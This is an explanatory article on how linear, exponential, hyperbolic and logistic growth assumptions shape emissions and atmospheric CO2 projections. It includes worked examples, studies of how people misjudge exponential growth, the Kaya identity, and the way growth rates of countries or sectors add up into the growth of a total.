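# Linear and exponential growth in emissions projections, and how trends carried too far become forecasts of doom

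## What an emissions projection assumes

An emissions projection is a calculation of how much of a pollutant people will release in future years if certain assumptions hold. Governments use projections to set targets, and climate scientists use them to estimate future warming. Some projections are a single curve through past data, while others come from large computer models of the energy system. All of them need a rule for how things grow. The two simplest are linear growth, which adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth, which adds the same percentage every year. The choice between them hardly matters over a few years, but over fifty years it can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

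The world's fossil carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, meaning those from fossil fuels and cement, rose from 5.9 billion tonnes a year in 1950 to 17.1 billion in 1973. These figures come from the Global Carbon Budget, the yearly accounts of an international research group, the Global Carbon Project. Openclimatedata's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists them in tonnes of carbon, which are multiplied by 3.664 to get tonnes of CO2. Suppose an analyst has only the 24 yearly values from 1950 to 1973 and wants to project emissions for 2025.

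A straight line fitted to the 24 points by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, rises by 0.46 billion tonnes a year and reaches 39.7 billion tonnes in 2025. For the exponential, the analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly emissions. That line has a slope of 0.045, which means growth of about 4.5% a year, and the curve reaches 172 billion tonnes in 2025. The observed figure is 38.4 billion tonnes, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026), which takes it from the newest edition of the budget.

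This does not prove the line right in general. It was not even the better description of the data in 1973, as the years inside the fitting period show:

| Year | Observed | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 1961 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 1973 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| 1990 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
| 2000 | 25.5 | 28.2 | 55.7 |
| 2010 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 87.4 |
| 2025 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 172 |

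*Fossil CO2 emissions in billion tonnes a year. Both curves use only the data for 1950–1973. The observed value for 2025 leaves out the CO2 that cement slowly reabsorbs, a correction of less than a billion tonnes.*

Up to 1973, the exponential fits the record more closely than the straight line in every row. The line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which usually means the data curve upward. An analyst choosing by fit alone would reasonably have picked the exponential, and the resulting projection would have been wrong by a factor of about four and a half.

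The line's success is also partly luck. Emissions rose unevenly, not by 0.46 billion tonnes every year. They fell in the early 1980s, were nearly 3 billion tonnes below the line in 2000, rose quickly over the next decade and then grew more slowly again, and they happen to be close to the line in 2025. The line fails completely when extended backwards, reaching zero in 1939, when the world emitted 4.5 billion tonnes.

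The 24 data points contained no sign of the event that ended the exponential trend. Marland and Rotty (1983), in *Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Fossil Fuels*, made the same logarithmic fit with the data then available and also got 4.5% a year for 1950–1973. For 1973 to 1981 they found less than half that rate, and they attributed most of the change to slower growth in oil and gas use after energy prices jumped. They warned that nine data points were few, but the break was visible within a decade. Even the lower rate would have been too high to extrapolate very far. Growth at half of 4.5% from the 1973 level leads to about 55 billion tonnes in 2025.

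Ending the data in 1973 is unfavorable to the projection because fast growth ended that year, and a fit over other years would give different numbers. Measurement errors explain almost none of the gap. Marland and Rotty estimated the uncertainty of each annual total at 6 to 10%, and thought the year-to-year changes were much better known than the totals.

The exponential is also more sensitive than the line to how it is fitted. If an analyst joins the 1950 figure to the 1973 figure instead of using least squares, the line gives 42 billion tonnes for 2025, about 2.5 billion more than before, while the exponential gives 187 billion instead of 172 billion. The exponential's growth rate rises from 4.5% to 4.6% and its 1973 level rises by half a billion tonnes. Together, these small changes add 15 billion tonnes to the 2025 projection, as much as the whole world emitted in 1970.

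### Four growth curves

Besides linear and exponential growth, two other patterns often appear in arguments about pollution. In the formulas below, E is emissions, E₀ is their starting level and t is the number of years since the start.

**Linear growth** follows E = E₀ + at, where a is the amount added each year. Because that amount stays the same while the total grows, the percentage rate falls over time. Emissions that start at 10 and rise by 0.5 a year grow by 5% at first, but by only 2.5% once they reach 20.

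**Exponential growth** follows E = E₀(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly growth rate (0.05 for 5%). The percentage stays the same, so the amount added each year grows. At 5%, a quantity of 10 gains 0.5 in its first year, and once it reaches 100 it gains 5 a year.

**Hyperbolic growth** is faster than exponential growth because the percentage rate rises with size. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the size, and the formula is E = E₀/(1 − t/T), which goes to infinity as t approaches T. If emissions start at 10 and initially grow at 5% a year, T is 20 years. They double to 20 in ten years, to 40 in the next five, and to 80 in the two and a half after that, and the formula gives no meaningful value from year 20 onwards. Real emissions can't grow to infinity, so a hyperbolic fit must fail before year T.

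**Logistic growth** begins almost exponentially, slows, and levels off at a ceiling K. Its formula is E = K/(1 + (K/E₀ − 1)e^(−rt)), where r is now the growth rate that would apply if there were no ceiling. The yearly increase is largest when E reaches K/2 and shrinks after that.

In the next table, all four curves start at 10 and initially grow at 5% a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 40.

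| Curve | Formula | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 + 0.5t | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Exponential | 10 × 1.05^t | 16.3 | 26.5 | 115 |
| Hyperbolic | 10/(1 − t/20) | 20 | infinite | none |
| Logistic | 40/(1 + 3e^(−t/15)) | 15.7 | 22.3 | 36.1 |

After ten years the linear, logistic and exponential curves lie within 9% of one another. A single recession or oil shock in the data could hide a difference of that size. After fifty years the exponential curve is more than three times as high as the other two. The linear and logistic curves are still close together at that point, although the logistic curve is about to level off while the linear curve will keep rising indefinitely.

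Dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate of exponential growth gives the approximate doubling time in years. (The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), and 70 is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of 2.) At 4.5% a year, a quantity doubles in between 15 and 16 years. It therefore doubles almost three and a half times in the 52 years from 1973 to 2025, growing about tenfold, from 16.5 billion tonnes to 172 billion. Linear growth has no fixed doubling time. The line in the table takes 20 years to go from 10 to 20, then 40 years to go from 20 to 40, and each further doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Famous predictions of disaster have relied on this contrast, from Thomas Malthus on population and food in 1798 to *The Limits to Growth* in 1972.

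### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

Whether 172 billion tonnes was a mistake depends on whether the analyst meant it as a projection or a forecast. A projection is a statement of what follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. As a projection, the number is still correct, because emissions would have reached 172 billion tonnes in 2025 if they had kept growing at the 1950–1973 rate. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and as a forecast the number was badly wrong.

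Readers can judge a forecast by waiting, but to judge a projection they have to ask whether anyone had reason to expect its assumptions to hold for as long as the calculation needs them to. In practice, people easily confuse the two. An author publishes a projection with its conditions, a newspaper or a ministry repeats the number without them, and readers take it for a forecast.

A scenario is a set of consistent assumptions, usually about population, income, technology and policy, from which a projection follows. People also use the word for the resulting curve. Researchers tend to write several scenarios at once, and often decline to say which is the most likely. The most important type in climate research is the baseline scenario, which assumes no new climate policy after a stated date. It shows where emissions would go if there were no further policy, so it can be useful even to someone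 who is sure that governments will act.

Even specialists use "projection" loosely. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published on 10 November 2026, "projects" fossil CO2 emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes for that year, 0.4% less than in 2025. Because more than ten months of the year had already passed, this is a forecast rather than a projection, and it comes with a range, as a forecast should. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the range as a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions could still increase slightly.

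Even the observed figures are revised slightly. In November 2025, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (Hausfather and Friedlingstein, 2025) gave an expected 38.1 billion tonnes for that year, where the budget now has 38.4 billion. The Global Carbon Project has since raised its estimates for past years by about 0.3 billion tonnes each, according to Carbon Brief, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought. That is enough to account for the difference. A change of 0.4%, or less than 0.2 billion tonnes, is therefore smaller than a routine revision of the data.

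### Flow and stock

Emissions are a flow, the amount released per year, and the pollution that has accumulated is a stock. For CO2, the stock that matters to the climate is the amount in the atmosphere, which scientists measure in parts per million (ppm).

Atmospheric CO2 can keep rising while annual fossil CO2 emissions fall, as in 2026. The Global Carbon Project expects the atmospheric concentration to average 427.7 ppm that year, up from 422.8 ppm in 2024 and 54% above the pre-industrial level. The 0.4% dip in fossil emissions makes no visible difference to that rise.

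An exponential projection's error also looks smaller in cumulative emissions than in yearly emissions. By 2024 the exponential from the worked example put yearly emissions at more than four times the recorded figure. Its total for 1974 to 2024 is about 3,350 billion tonnes, compared with about 1,375 billion in the record and 1,410 billion on the straight line. That total is too high by a factor of 2.4, a smaller error because the exponential was not yet far above recorded emissions in the early years.

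Total CO2 emissions are the sum of fossil emissions and emissions from land-use change, such as deforestation. The Global Carbon Project puts the 2026 total at 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion, and Carbon Brief calls it a record. Fossil emissions fall in the same year, so all of the increase comes from land use, where a strong El Niño has brought dry conditions, peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia. Land-use emissions are harder to estimate than fossil emissions, which makes the record less certain.

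The decline in fossil emissions is not yet a turning point either. Most of it comes from oil, whose emissions fell 1.9% after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz, while emissions from coal rose slightly. Ritchie and Rosado, in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, describe a small reduction within an upward trend. The longer-term slowdown is better established. Total CO2 emissions grew by 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 and by 0.3% a year in the decade to 2025. By the rule of 70, emissions would double in about 41 years at the first rate and in more than 230 at the second. Neither figure is a credible forecast, but the difference between them shows how much a projection depends on the decade it is based on.

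A projection requires several decisions, made in order. The analyst first decides whether the record of past emissions shows linear or exponential growth. The next step is to split emissions into their drivers, such as population, income, and the energy and carbon required per unit of income, and choose a curve for each. The analyst then tests for decoupling by checking whether emissions per unit of income are falling fast enough to offset economic growth. After that, the analyst converts the yearly flows into a stock, and finally decides how many years ahead the curves can be trusted.

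## Deciding whether the data show linear or exponential growth

The simplest way to decide is to plot the record and look at it, but this works badly with exponential growth. The best-known evidence comes from a 1975 study in which the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for several successive years and asked them to extend it by intuition. In one series of this kind, the index runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so five years later it should reach 22,026.

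People's answers were far too low. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, sum up the 1975 results with a small model. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people extend it as though it multiplied by αe^(βb). β is the share of the exponent they take into account, and α is a correction that varies from person to person and is usually 1 or a little more. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above b is 1, so a person with an α of 1 who sees numbers multiplies by 1.22 a year and gets about 400, less than 2% of the right answer. From a graph the same person would get about 180. Both estimates are lower than the 613 given by a straight line through the last two points.

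A longer record doesn't help people project exponential growth, according to a follow-up experiment, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Inverting the numbers does help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series, the equivalent of reporting land per person instead of people per square mile. The median student then accounted for more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter got the answers about right. Inverting the numbers helped less when the series were shown as graphs.

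Psychologists disagree about how people extend exponential data. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argues that people continue the data with a low-order polynomial, such as a straight line or a parabola, rather than misjudging an exponential. Timmers and Wagenaar had already answered an earlier version of this argument. A straight line through a falling exponential drops too fast, so the students they tested would have overestimated the change if they had used one, but they underestimated it.

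The finding that people underestimate exponential growth has held up well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. People make the same error about growth they have just lived through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each day from 17 to 21 March 2020. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

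A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal percentage changes, removes much of the error in predicting exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 participants on epidemic curves. Their underestimation was worst on ordinary axes late in an epidemic, while many of their predictions on logarithmic axes came close to the target. However, an editorial, *Highlights in psychology*, describes an experiment in which people made more mistakes with logarithmic axes when describing a graph and more with ordinary axes when predicting from it, so it makes sense to draw both.

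These experiments measure whether people can extrapolate, but not whether extrapolating is wise, because the right answer assumes that nothing interrupts the growth. Someone in 1973 who badly underestimated exponential growth would have come closer to today's emissions than someone who calculated it correctly.

### Testing the shape of a curve

On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, linear growth bends downwards, and hyperbolic growth bends upwards. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, draw the three curves on several kinds of axes. On ordinary axes, the hyperbolic curve starts out slower than the other two and then overtakes them explosively, so it is easy to miss until late.

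A better plot for hyperbolic growth, recommended by Yakovenko (2025) in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, shows one divided by the quantity over time. The points fall in a straight line to zero if the growth is hyperbolic. World population followed such a line from about 1800 to 2000. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend and announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The points have been bending away from the line since 2000, and the world had a little over eight billion people on the predicted day.

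A more direct test is to check whether the yearly increment or the yearly growth rate stays constant. Looking only at increments can cause false alarms. In January 2007 *The Guardian* reported that atmospheric CO2 had risen by 1.5 ppm a year from 1970 to 2000 but by 2.2 ppm a year since 2001, and that this surge raised fears of runaway warming. *A New Look at Anthropogenic Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (Hofmann and Tans, 2008) begins with this report, then subtracts the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm and examines the remainder. The remainder's yearly increment had grown from about 0.5 to 2 ppm over half a century, while its growth rate had stayed near 2.3%. The paper's fitted exponential rises by an average of 1.4 ppm a year between 1970 and 2000 and by 2.1 ppm a year between 2001 and 2006, so nearly all of the reported surge was a continuation of the same exponential growth.

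Annual increases are too noisy to compare using single years, so the analyst has to average over several. If a quantity grows at 2% a year, its annual increase is only about 50% larger in the twentieth year than in the first, and one recession can hide that difference.

Analysts can hardly tell linear from exponential growth over a short period by checking which curve fits better. If emissions start at 10 billion tonnes and grow at exactly 2% a year for twenty years, a straight line fitted to them accounts for 99.7% of their variance and is never more than about 1.5% off. Yet fifty years after the data end, the exponential reaches 40 billion tonnes and the line only 27 billion. Real emissions data contain errors and bumps much larger than 1.5%, so a high R² (the share of variance a curve accounts for) is almost no help in choosing which curve to extend.

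A fairer test is to fit both curves to the earlier years of the record, extend them over the later years and compare their errors there. A single test can favor one curve by chance, so the analyst should repeat it from several starting points.

All of this assumes that one curve describes the whole period. To check for a break, the analyst subtracts the fitted curve from the data and examines the differences, called residuals. If they scatter around zero, the curve fits. If they stay on one side and keep growing, the old trend has probably ended. Hofmann and Tans proposed using the yearly average residual to detect the end of exponential growth in atmospheric CO2. It had stayed within about 1% for the previous fourteen years. The two largest dips in the record followed the eruptions of Agung and Pinatubo, and the data later returned to the curve, so even a large departure may be temporary.

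An analyst who can put a break in the trend anywhere will always find a place where it improves the fit. A break is much more believable when it has a known cause, such as the 1973 oil shock.

None of these tests can detect a ceiling that is still far away, so the analyst has to learn about it from something other than the curve. In logistic growth the percentage rate is r(1 − E/K), where r is the rate without a ceiling, E is the current level and K is the ceiling. If r is 5%, the quantity takes 48 years to rise tenfold from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and its growth rate falls only from 4.95% to 4.5%. With ordinary data, the record looks exponential throughout that period. Near the middle of its rise, a logistic curve looks linear instead. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most or all of the usual examples of exponential growth take place under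 some limit, so a logistic model may suit the long run better.

### Fossil CO2 emissions

The table below applies these tests to fossil CO2 emissions. The last two columns show the 2025 emissions projected by a line and an exponential, each drawn through only the first and last years of the period. Actual emissions in 2025 were 38.4 billion tonnes.

| Period | Added per year | Growth per year | Line in 2025 | Exponential in 2025 |
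|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1961 | 0.32 | 4.3% | 29.8 | 141 |
| 1961–1973 | 0.64 | 5.1% | 50.5 | 229 |
| 1973–1990 | 0.33 | 1.7% | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.28 | 1.2% | 32.5 | 34.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 0.78 | 2.7% | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| 2010–2025 | 0.34 | 1.0% | | |

*Fossil CO2 in billion tonnes, calculated from Global Carbon Budget figures for the first and last year of each period. Recent revisions to the data could lower the last increment by about 0.02.*

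The first two rows fit exponential growth better than linear growth up to 1973. The amount added each year doubled between the two periods, while the percentage rate rose only from 4.3% to 5.1%. If anything, growth was slightly faster than exponential. After 1973, the rate fell by two thirds. If it had stayed at its 1961–1973 level, emissions would have reached 40 billion tonnes in 1990 instead of 22.7 billion.

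After 1973 neither column is constant. The world added roughly 0.3 billion tonnes a year from 1973 to 1990, again in the 1990s and again after 2010. The percentage rate fell from each of these periods to the next, as it must when growth is linear. But the 2000s don't fit this pattern, because the world added 0.78 billion tonnes a year. The best short description is probably linear growth with a surge in the 2000s.

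The projections don't consistently favour one curve either. The line comes closer to actual emissions in 2025 when projected from the 2000s or from either period before 1973, and the exponential comes closer when projected from 1973–1990 or the 1990s. Both curves are 4 to 6 billion tonnes too low when projected from the 1990s, and 7 to 11 billion tonnes too high when projected from the 2000s. The choice between these decades mattered more than the choice of curve, since the lines from the two decades differ by 12.5 billion tonnes, whereas the line and the exponential from the 1990s differ by 1.6 billion.

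Multiplying the annual growth rate by the number of years ahead shows roughly when the choice between a line and an exponential matters. For growth of 1.2% a year over 25 years, the product is 0.3. Up to a product of about 0.5, an exponential stays within 10% of a line that starts with the same slope. The exponential is 36% higher at 1 and about three and a half times as high at 2.5. The projection from 1961–1973 has a product of 2.6, which is why its linear and exponential results are so far apart.

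*Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* (Raupach et al., 2007), published during the surge, found that growth in fossil emissions had risen from 1.1% a year in the 1990s to more than 3% a year in 2000–2004. The paper was right that emissions had accelerated, and growth stayed high for the rest of the decade. But the higher rate was based on only a few years. Growth of 3% a year from 2000 onwards would have brought emissions to 53 billion tonnes in 2025, nearly 40% above the actual level. The paper was describing recent growth, but a reader who mistook it for the new long-term trend would have found little evidence to the contrary in the data available at the time.

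Total CO2 emissions have slowed even more than fossil emissions. They grew by 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015, adding about 0.6 billion tonnes each year, and have since grown by 0.3% a year, adding little more than 0.1 billion. Both the percentage and the tonnes added each year fell by about four fifths, so neither a line nor an exponential fits the two decades together. Part of the slowdown comes from land use, where emissions declined over the past decade, according to the Global Carbon Project. Ten years is still a short period, and the example of the 2000s is a reason for caution about extending the trend from a slow decade as well as a fast one.

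Emissions in one part of the world can also follow a different growth pattern from the global total. India's emissions grew by an average of 3.5% a year over the last decade, a rate that would double them in about 20 years, and the Global Carbon Project expects a rise of 4.4% in 2026. It expects emissions to fall that year by 0.9% in China, which produces 32% of the world's fossil CO2, by 1.3% in the United States and by 1.5% in the European Union. If one part kept growing exponentially while the rest stood still, the growth rate of the total would rise every year, because the growing part would make up a larger share of it. An analyst who tested only the total might see a nearly flat line and miss the exponential growth for a long time.

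### Atmospheric CO2

The concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere has followed a much smoother path than emissions. Rust, Rotty and Marland (1979), in *Inferences Drawn From Atmospheric Data*, had already fitted an exponential to the measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the longest direct record, after allowing for a constant pre-industrial level and for seasonal and longer cycles. Three decades later, Hofmann and Tans described the concentration with this formula:

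C = 280 + 34.5 × 2^((year − 1958)/31)

The excess over 280 ppm was 34.5 ppm in 1958 and doubled every 31 years. The slowdown in emissions left no visible mark on this curve, although the doubling time of fossil emissions lengthened from 16 to 45 years after 1980. Hofmann and Tans explained the steady growth by the exponential growth of population and economic output, and expected it to continue until something broke that link. (A stock also smooths out changes in the flow that feeds it.)

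For 2026 the formula gives 437.8 ppm, about 10 ppm more than the 427.7 ppm the Global Carbon Project expects. The residual is −6% of the excess, far outside the 1% band that Hofmann and Tans observed. By their own test, exponential growth at the old rate has ended. Mauna Loa readings differ from the global average by only a ppm or two, too little to change this conclusion. Hofmann and Tans's chart also showed the concentration reaching 450 ppm in 2028. That would now take a rise of 11 ppm a year, compared with about 2.5 ppm a year since 2024.

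A straight line would have predicted the 2026 concentration better than the exponential did. In 2008 the fitted curve stood at 385.5 ppm and was rising by 2.4 ppm a year. Continuing at that pace gives 428 ppm in 2026, which is almost exactly right. The rise of 2.2 ppm a year that *The Guardian* had reported gives 425 ppm, which is still closer than the exponential. The excess has grown by an average of 1.9% a year since 2008, and at that rate it would now take about 37 years to double.

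This doesn't mean that the stock has stopped accelerating altogether, and the result depends on the baseline and the period. Taking logarithms of the concentration without subtracting 280 ppm makes the growth look faster than exponential, because the growth rate on the fitted curve rises from 0.25% a year in 1958 to 0.6% in 2008. After the subtraction, the same curve is exactly exponential. *The exponential increase in anthropogenic atmospheric carbon dioxide* (Hofmann, 2009), a conference abstract from January 2009, gives a doubling time of about 35 years since the late 1700s. If both figures are right, the excess grew faster after 1958 than before, so a constant exponential rate doesn't fit the whole period.

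Hüsler and Sornette think the growth was faster than exponential. They compared an exponential with a more general hyperbolic curve, a(T − t)^(−1/δ) + c, in which T is the year the formula reaches infinity. They also proposed a mechanism in which a larger population speeds up technical progress and better technology speeds up population growth, so that the two together can grow faster than exponentially even when neither would alone.

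Hüsler and Sornette's evidence is weaker than their paper's title suggests. The exponential and hyperbolic curves fit equally well when each is fitted to only the ice-core data for 1850–1954 or only the air-sample data for 1959–2009. The hyperbolic curve fits better only when the two sets are joined, which Hüsler and Sornette admit is not fully justified because the sources differ. Even then, its squared error is only 12% lower. It also has four adjustable numbers where the exponential has three, and it includes the exponential as a limiting case, so it can't fit worse.

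Their second reason is that the fitted exponential rate more than doubled, from 0.66% a year in the earlier period to 1.6% in the later one. But each fit has its own baseline, and a change in the baseline can offset a change in the rate. An exponential fitted to both periods together has a rate of 2.4%, higher than in either period alone.

Seventeen more years of data have hardly helped to separate the exponential curve from the hyperbolic one. If the curves keep the shapes Hüsler and Sornette published for 1959–2009 and both pass through about 315 ppm in 1959 and 388 ppm in 2009, the exponential gives 429 ppm for 2026 and the hyperbolic curve gives 432 ppm. This exponential does much better than the one from Hofmann and Tans because its baseline is about 255 ppm instead of 280 ppm. However, the lower baseline is physically less plausible, since ice cores put the pre-industrial level at 280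 ppm, within about 2 ppm.

Yakovenko fits the atmospheric CO2 concentration since 1700 with an S-shaped curve that starts out hyperbolic and eventually levels off. The curve gives 431 ppm for 2026, and its yearly rise peaks at 2.9 ppm in 2030.

| Curve | Data used | 2026 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential above 280 ppm (Hofmann and Tans) | to 2008 | 438 | 1,110 |
| Exponential with fitted baseline (Hüsler and Sornette) | 1959–2009 | 429 | 820 |
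| Hyperbolic with fitted baseline (Hüsler and Sornette) | 1959–2009 | 432 | 1,430 |
| S-shaped (Yakovenko) | 1700–2023 | 431 | 560 |

*Atmospheric CO2 in ppm, calculated from the published parameters. The expected value for 2026 is 427.7 ppm.*

The last three curves are within 3 ppm of one another in 2026, but the highest and lowest are about 870 ppm apart in 2100. Hüsler and Sornette regard the infinity in their formula as a sign that the system will change before then, and Yakovenko calls predictions beyond about 2070 unreliable. The lowest figure depends on the bend in the S-shaped curve. Yakovenko took the year of that bend, 2030, from a fit to world population, not from the CO2 record, and calls the eventual levelling off an optimistic assumption.

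## Splitting emissions into drivers, and when they grow exponentially

Fossil CO2 emissions grew roughly exponentially until 1973 and roughly linearly afterwards, but the emissions record alone gives no reason for the change. To look for one, analysts split emissions into the quantities behind them, which they call drivers. The usual split is the Kaya identity, after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, who presented it in 1990:

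CO2 emissions = population × income per person × energy intensity × carbon intensity

Income per person is gross domestic product (GDP) divided by population. Energy intensity is energy use per unit of GDP, and carbon intensity is CO2 emissions per unit of energy. With E for emissions, P for population, Y for GDP and Q for energy, the formula becomes:

E = P × (Y/P) × (Q/Y) × (E/Q)

P, Y and Q each appear once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, and they cancel to leave E = E. So the equation is true for any country in any year.

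Kaya's formula is a version of the older IPAT formula, in which environmental impact equals population times affluence times technology. *Baseline scenarios*, part of a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), traces IPAT to a 1971 paper by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren. IPAT works for any pollutant, where "technology" means pollution per unit of income. The Kaya identity splits that term into energy intensity and carbon intensity, so it suits CO2 from energy use. Emissions from deforestation and from the chemical reactions in cement production must be calculated separately.

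### Adding up the growth rates

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln E = ln P + ln(Y/P) + ln(Q/Y) + ln(E/Q)

A quantity's growth rate is the slope of its logarithm over time, so the growth rate of emissions is the sum of the growth rates of population, income per person, energy intensity and carbon intensity.

Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) measure these rates over several years in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*. They subtract the logarithm of a driver's first value from that of its last and divide by the number of years. Rates measured this way add up exactly, while ordinary yearly percentages add up only approximately, though the error is tiny when they are small. For example, yearly rates of 1%, 2%, −1% and −0.3% sum to 1.7% but compound to 1.68%.

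Emissions grow exponentially only while the sum of the four rates is positive and constant. The individual rates can change as long as the changes offset each other. If population growth slows by half a percentage point and income growth speeds up by the same amount, emissions keep growing at the same rate. Nothing guarantees such offsets, so an analyst who extends an exponential is assuming either that all four rates will stay constant or that their changes will keep offsetting each other.

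The sum of the drivers' growth rates shrinks over time in linear growth and rises in hyperbolic growth. Emissions fall when the sum is negative. As the IPCC (2007) points out, this requires energy intensity and carbon intensity together to fall faster than population and income together grow.

Data for 2025, the latest full year, cover all four terms. World GDP grew by about 3.1% and CO2 emissions from burning fuel by about 0.5%, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Energy supply grew by about 1%, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*, and world population grew by about 0.9%. Subtraction gives the other three terms: 3.1 − 0.9 = 2.2% for income per person, 1 − 3.1 = −2.1% for energy intensity, and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5% for carbon intensity. For comparison, the IPCC's *Introduction* to the drivers of emissions, from its 2000 report on emissions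 scenarios, gives rough averages since the middle of the 19th century.

| Growth per year | Since mid-19th century | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Income per person | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Energy intensity | −1.0% | −2.1% |
| Carbon intensity | −0.3% | −0.5% |
| **CO2 from energy** | **1.7%** | **0.5%** |

The world economy grew at almost the same rate in 2025 as over the long run, but emissions grew more slowly than their long-run rate because the intensities fell faster. Energy intensity accounts for most of the difference. One year doesn't establish a trend, but SRM360's *Breaking down the rise in emissions*, which charts all four drivers, shows that energy intensity also fell the most between 1990 and 2024.

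The 0.5% is the difference between two much larger numbers, economic growth of 3.1% and a combined fall in the intensities of 2.6%, so it is very sensitive to errors in either. If energy intensity had fallen by 1.6% instead of 2.1%, emissions would have grown by 1%, twice as fast. Over fifty years, growth of 0.5% a year raises emissions by 28%, and growth of 1% raises them by 64%.

Errors in energy supply or GDP do less harm because these quantities cancel out. If energy supply actually grew by 1.3% in 2025, then energy intensity fell by only 1.8% and carbon intensity fell by 0.8%, but the sum is still 0.5%. Burgess and colleagues note that world GDP grows faster when economists convert currencies at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for local prices, than at market exchange rates, because poor countries then count for more. Switching to purchasing-power parity raises the growth of income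 per person and lowers the growth of energy intensity by the same amount, so the sum again stays the same. An analyst who takes the two terms from sources that use different conversions gets the wrong sum.

### Adding up countries and sectors

Multiplying exponentials gives another exponential, which is why constant rates in the Kaya identity produce exponential emissions. Adding exponentials does not, unless they all grow at the same rate. Suppose total emissions consist of several parts, such as countries or sectors. Part k grows at a constant rate rₖ and makes up a share sₖ of the total. The growth rate r of the total then changes as follows:

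1. r = Σ sₖrₖ
2. dsₖ/dt = sₖ(rₖ − r)
3. dr/dt = Σ rₖsₖ(rₖ − r) = Σ sₖ(rₖ − r)²

The total grows at the average of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their emissions (line 1). A part's share increases if the part grows faster than the total (line 2). Differentiating line 1 and substituting line 2 gives line 3. The last step in line 3 subtracts r × Σ sₖ(rₖ − r), which is zero because the weighted deviations from a weighted average always cancel out.

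The right-hand side of line 3 is the emissions-weighted variance of the parts' growth rates. A variance is never negative, so the total's growth rate rises every year unless all the parts grow equally fast. Demographers call this Keyfitz's result, after Nathan Keyfitz, who studied it in populations.

Take 20 units of emissions that stay flat and 10 units that grow at 5% a year.

| Year | Growing part | Total | Growth rate of total |
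|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 16.3 | 36.3 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 26.5 | 46.5 | 2.9% |
| 30 | 43.2 | 63.2 | 3.4% |
| 40 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 114.7 | 134.7 | 4.3% |

Each part's growth rate stays constant, but the growth rate of the total climbs from 1.7% to about 4.3%. At the start the variance is 0.00056, so the total's growth rate rises by about 0.056 percentage points a year. It rises fastest after about 14 years, when the two parts are equally large, and then approaches 5% more and more slowly. Projecting the total at its initial rate gives 69 units in year 50, about half the 135 units from projecting the parts separately.

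The same effect slows a decline. If the 20 units fell by 1% a year and the 10 units by 5%, the total would fall by 2.3% a year at first but by only 1.2% a year after fifty years, because the slowly falling part would make up most of the remaining emissions.

In reality the parts' growth rates change too. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) proves a more general formula, in which the change in the total's growth rate equals the average change in the parts' growth rates plus the variance of those rates. In the paper's data on world population, countries' growth rates were falling by an average of 0.0046 percentage points a year around the start of 1979, but the variance added 0.0079 points, so world population growth was still speeding up. Three years later, the average fall had reached 0.0155 points, which was larger than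 the variance, and world population growth was slowing.

This formula explains why a country-by-country projection at constant rates accelerates by construction. Keeping every rate constant sets the average change to zero and leaves only the variance, so growth in the projected total speeds up even if no country's growth ever has. Likewise, a rising growth rate in a total does not prove that growth in any part of it has sped up. *Heterogeneity and the implied dynamics of regional growth rates* raises the possibility that the total sped up without its parts doing so in the "nonmetropolitan turnaround", a period of unexpectedly fast population growth outside American cities.

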